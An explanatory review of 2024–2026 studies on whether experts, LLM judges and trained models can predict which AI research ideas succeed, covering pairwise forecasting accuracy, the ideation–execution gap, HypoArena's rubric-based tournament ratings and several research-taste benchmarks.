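In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons directly against results. They collected pairs of AI research ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). Both ideas in a pair came from the same published paper, so differences between laboratories couldn't decide the winner. The judge read a description of each idea, with the results removed, and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

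The team recruited 25 researchers with relevant backgrounds to judge 45 pairs about language models. Five of them judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and the majority's choice was taken as the answer.

| Judge | Right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts did no better than chance. The second row overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about 15 points, so the experts may have some skill, and the AI system's lead over them is less certain than it looks.

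Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is a little more than chance would produce. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each toss helps to decide what the majority is. The experts' agreement didn't help them find the better idea. In a separate test on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had failed, complexity often misled the experts.

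The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of the full test of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description may slightly understate their performance. Each model judged every pair in both orders and was marked wrong if its answer changed, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%.

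The trained system still relied somewhat on superficial features. Wen and colleagues had a model suggest hundreds of features that might sway it, such as a focus on a specialised task. Averaged over 289 of them, the system's accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one.

They also tested the system on 33 comparisons, each between a new, unpublished idea and an existing method. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

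A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), used public leaderboards to build a larger set of 11,488 pairs, each decided on a single benchmark. It trained a small model that reached 77.1% accuracy, while GPT-5 without special training reached 61.1%. Both studies suggest that learning from past results helps more than general ability. But o3 and GPT-5 are now more than a year old, and newer models may need less special training.

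### The same ideas before and after the work

Carrying out new ideas is a stricter test than predicting published results, because papers mostly report ideas that someone thought worth finishing. The ideas for the largest such test came from an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left about 5% of them, or roughly 200 per topic.

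The researchers ran a five-round tournament to pick the best of the AI's ideas. In each round, the model compared ideas with similar scores so far, and the winner of each comparison got a point. They chose comparison because models were poor at predicting a paper's review scores directly. When Claude was shown one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. A researcher also picked 49 ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the 49 that the tournament picked. Expert reviewers then rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

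In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each idea took 103 hours on average. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects. The ratings before and after the work were both absolute scores from 1 to 10.

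| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on every measure afterward. The final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more. One reason is that reviewers who saw only an idea tended to assume its experiments would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. For six of the AI's ideas, the researchers had saved money by using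 an automatic test instead of a planned study with human judges, but excluding these ideas didn't change the conclusions.

An idea's score beforehand was also a poor guide to its score afterwards. For the overall rating, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. We can convert these correlations into comparisons, much as Benton and Gallacher did with essay marks. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the idea with the higher early score would also have the higher later score in about 47% of pairs of AI ideas and 55% of pairs of human ideas. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas, but they are close to the 48.9% for the experts in Wen and colleagues' test. We can't tell from this study whether judges who compared the ideas side by side would have done better.

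On average, both groups' ideas scored well below the line for acceptance at a major conference, even though the AI's ideas were the best of a large pool and the human ones came from experienced researchers. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means a clear rejection, 4 means not good enough, and 6 is just above the line. Comparing the two groups without absolute scores would have shown which was better, but not that both were below the line.

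### Rubrics for comparing hypotheses

HypoArena, a benchmark from July 2026, compares whole sets of hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, including research papers, accident reports and financial analyses. A model reads what is left and proposes explanations worth investigating. For example, given a burst of server errors and some incomplete logs, it might suggest that a program is leaking memory or that two programs are waiting for each other.

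An LLM judge then compares two models' hypotheses using a written rubric. The criteria are whether the hypotheses fit the facts, offer insight and come with good evidence or a way to test them. When several hypotheses are allowed, the criteria also include whether they cover a wide enough range, differ from one another and would help an investigator.

Zhong and colleagues rejected absolute scores as the main measure because the scores bunched together near the top. On a 1-to-5 scale with the same rubric, 95% to 98% of scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher, and the models' averages in each field were within one point of each other. In the comparisons, the models were 345 to 490 rating points apart.

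The wider spread helps with ranking, but it isn't evidence that the differences matter, since a small advantage can produce a huge gap if the judge always detects it. The high marks may also be partly deserved. Zhong and colleagues keep them as a secondary measure because a ranking can't show whether all the models are strong or all are weak.

The judge sees each pair in both orders and can call one side much better, slightly better or about equal. These verdicts count as 1, 0.75 and 0.5 of a win, and the two orders are averaged. The ratings come from Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives ties a probability of their own:

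P(tie) = θ√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + θ√(π_A π_B))

A larger θ makes ties more common. If θ is 0.5, two equal competitors tie 20% of the time, and two whose strengths differ tenfold tie 13% of the time. Doubling both strengths leaves these probabilities the same, so modelling ties this way doesn't give the scale a zero point.

As a check, experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons. Their ranking and the LLM judge's ranking agreed on the order of about 95% of all pairs of models, but only about 76% in biomedicine. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for experts in most fields, but Wen and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat expert agreement as proof that a hypothesis is right.

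Zhong and colleagues also entered hypotheses drawn from the original documents as an anonymous competitor, which came fourth out of 16. Even in the accident cases, where those hypotheses came from official investigations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated 47 points higher than this competitor. A model can apparently win with a broad, well-argued set of possibilities whether or not it includes the cause investigators settled on. That may be reasonable at the start of an investigation, when ruling out a good possibility too early is a mistake, but it means the ranking doesn't measure which competitor's hypotheses were right.

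The only outside check was weak. Hypotheses drawn from accepted machine learning papers rated 47 points higher than those drawn from rejected ones, but acceptance is also a judgment by reviewers, and Zhong and colleagues don't treat it as proof of quality.

### Measuring research taste

Several projects from 2026 try to measure research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They differ mainly in what they count as the right answer.

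*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which of two papers other researchers cited more. The papers come from the same field and period, and the model is given their titles and abstracts. GPT-5.4 was right 81.6% of the time, and a smaller model trained on such pairs was right 82.7% of the time. The trained model did about as well on papers published after its training data ended. It also predicted which of two papers got better review scores, with 88.5% accuracy, and which got more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy.

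The 82.7% is about 6 points higher than trained systems scored when predicting which idea works, but citations don't measure whether an idea works. Papers on a popular topic attract citations whether or not the method is good, and a widely cited paper can fail to replicate. Tong and colleagues also point out that some important papers get few citations at first.

They then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The model writes several ideas at once, and each earns a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. An idea that beats all the others gets a reward of 1 even if the whole group is poor. In 81.5% of comparisons, three LLM judges preferred the ideas the larger model wrote after this training to those it wrote before. Nobody carried the ideas out, so this result, like Co-Scientist's rising ratings, is evidence about what LLM judges like.

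Other projects anchor their rankings to peer-review decisions. *LigBench* (2026) compares each new idea with related papers from a collection of 11,164 conference papers whose acceptance category is known. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) first checked that its tournament could tell accepted from rejected papers, then found that its 402 best AI ideas fell between the two groups. Comparing AI ideas with reviewed papers is more informative than ranking them only against each other. But an idea taken from a finished paper has usually been through experiments and revision, so the comparison may be unfair to the new ideas.

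Some projects decide the right answer by vote. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) treats the majority choice of its expert raters as correct for each pair. A model that matched Wen and colleagues' experts perfectly would get full marks on such a test but would pick the idea that works in only half of the pairs. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) shows later evidence to three AI models and takes their majority vote, so the label depends on how those models interpret the evidence.

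*IdeaTaste* (2026) checks whether AI agents choose the problems and methods that researchers went on to choose. It states that a match doesn't make an idea good, since a field may overlook a valuable direction. Experts who didn't know the source of each idea also compared AI proposals and human papers that matched nothing. They rated the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, but these ratings are also forecasts.

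Most ideas that lose a comparison never get a result, because researchers carry out the ones they prefer. Testing a judge directly would require carrying out the losing ideas too. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out both ideas in 100 pairs would take about 20,600 hours, and the estimate of the judge's accuracy would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Si and colleagues hope that AI agents will eventually do this work, which would save researchers much of that time.
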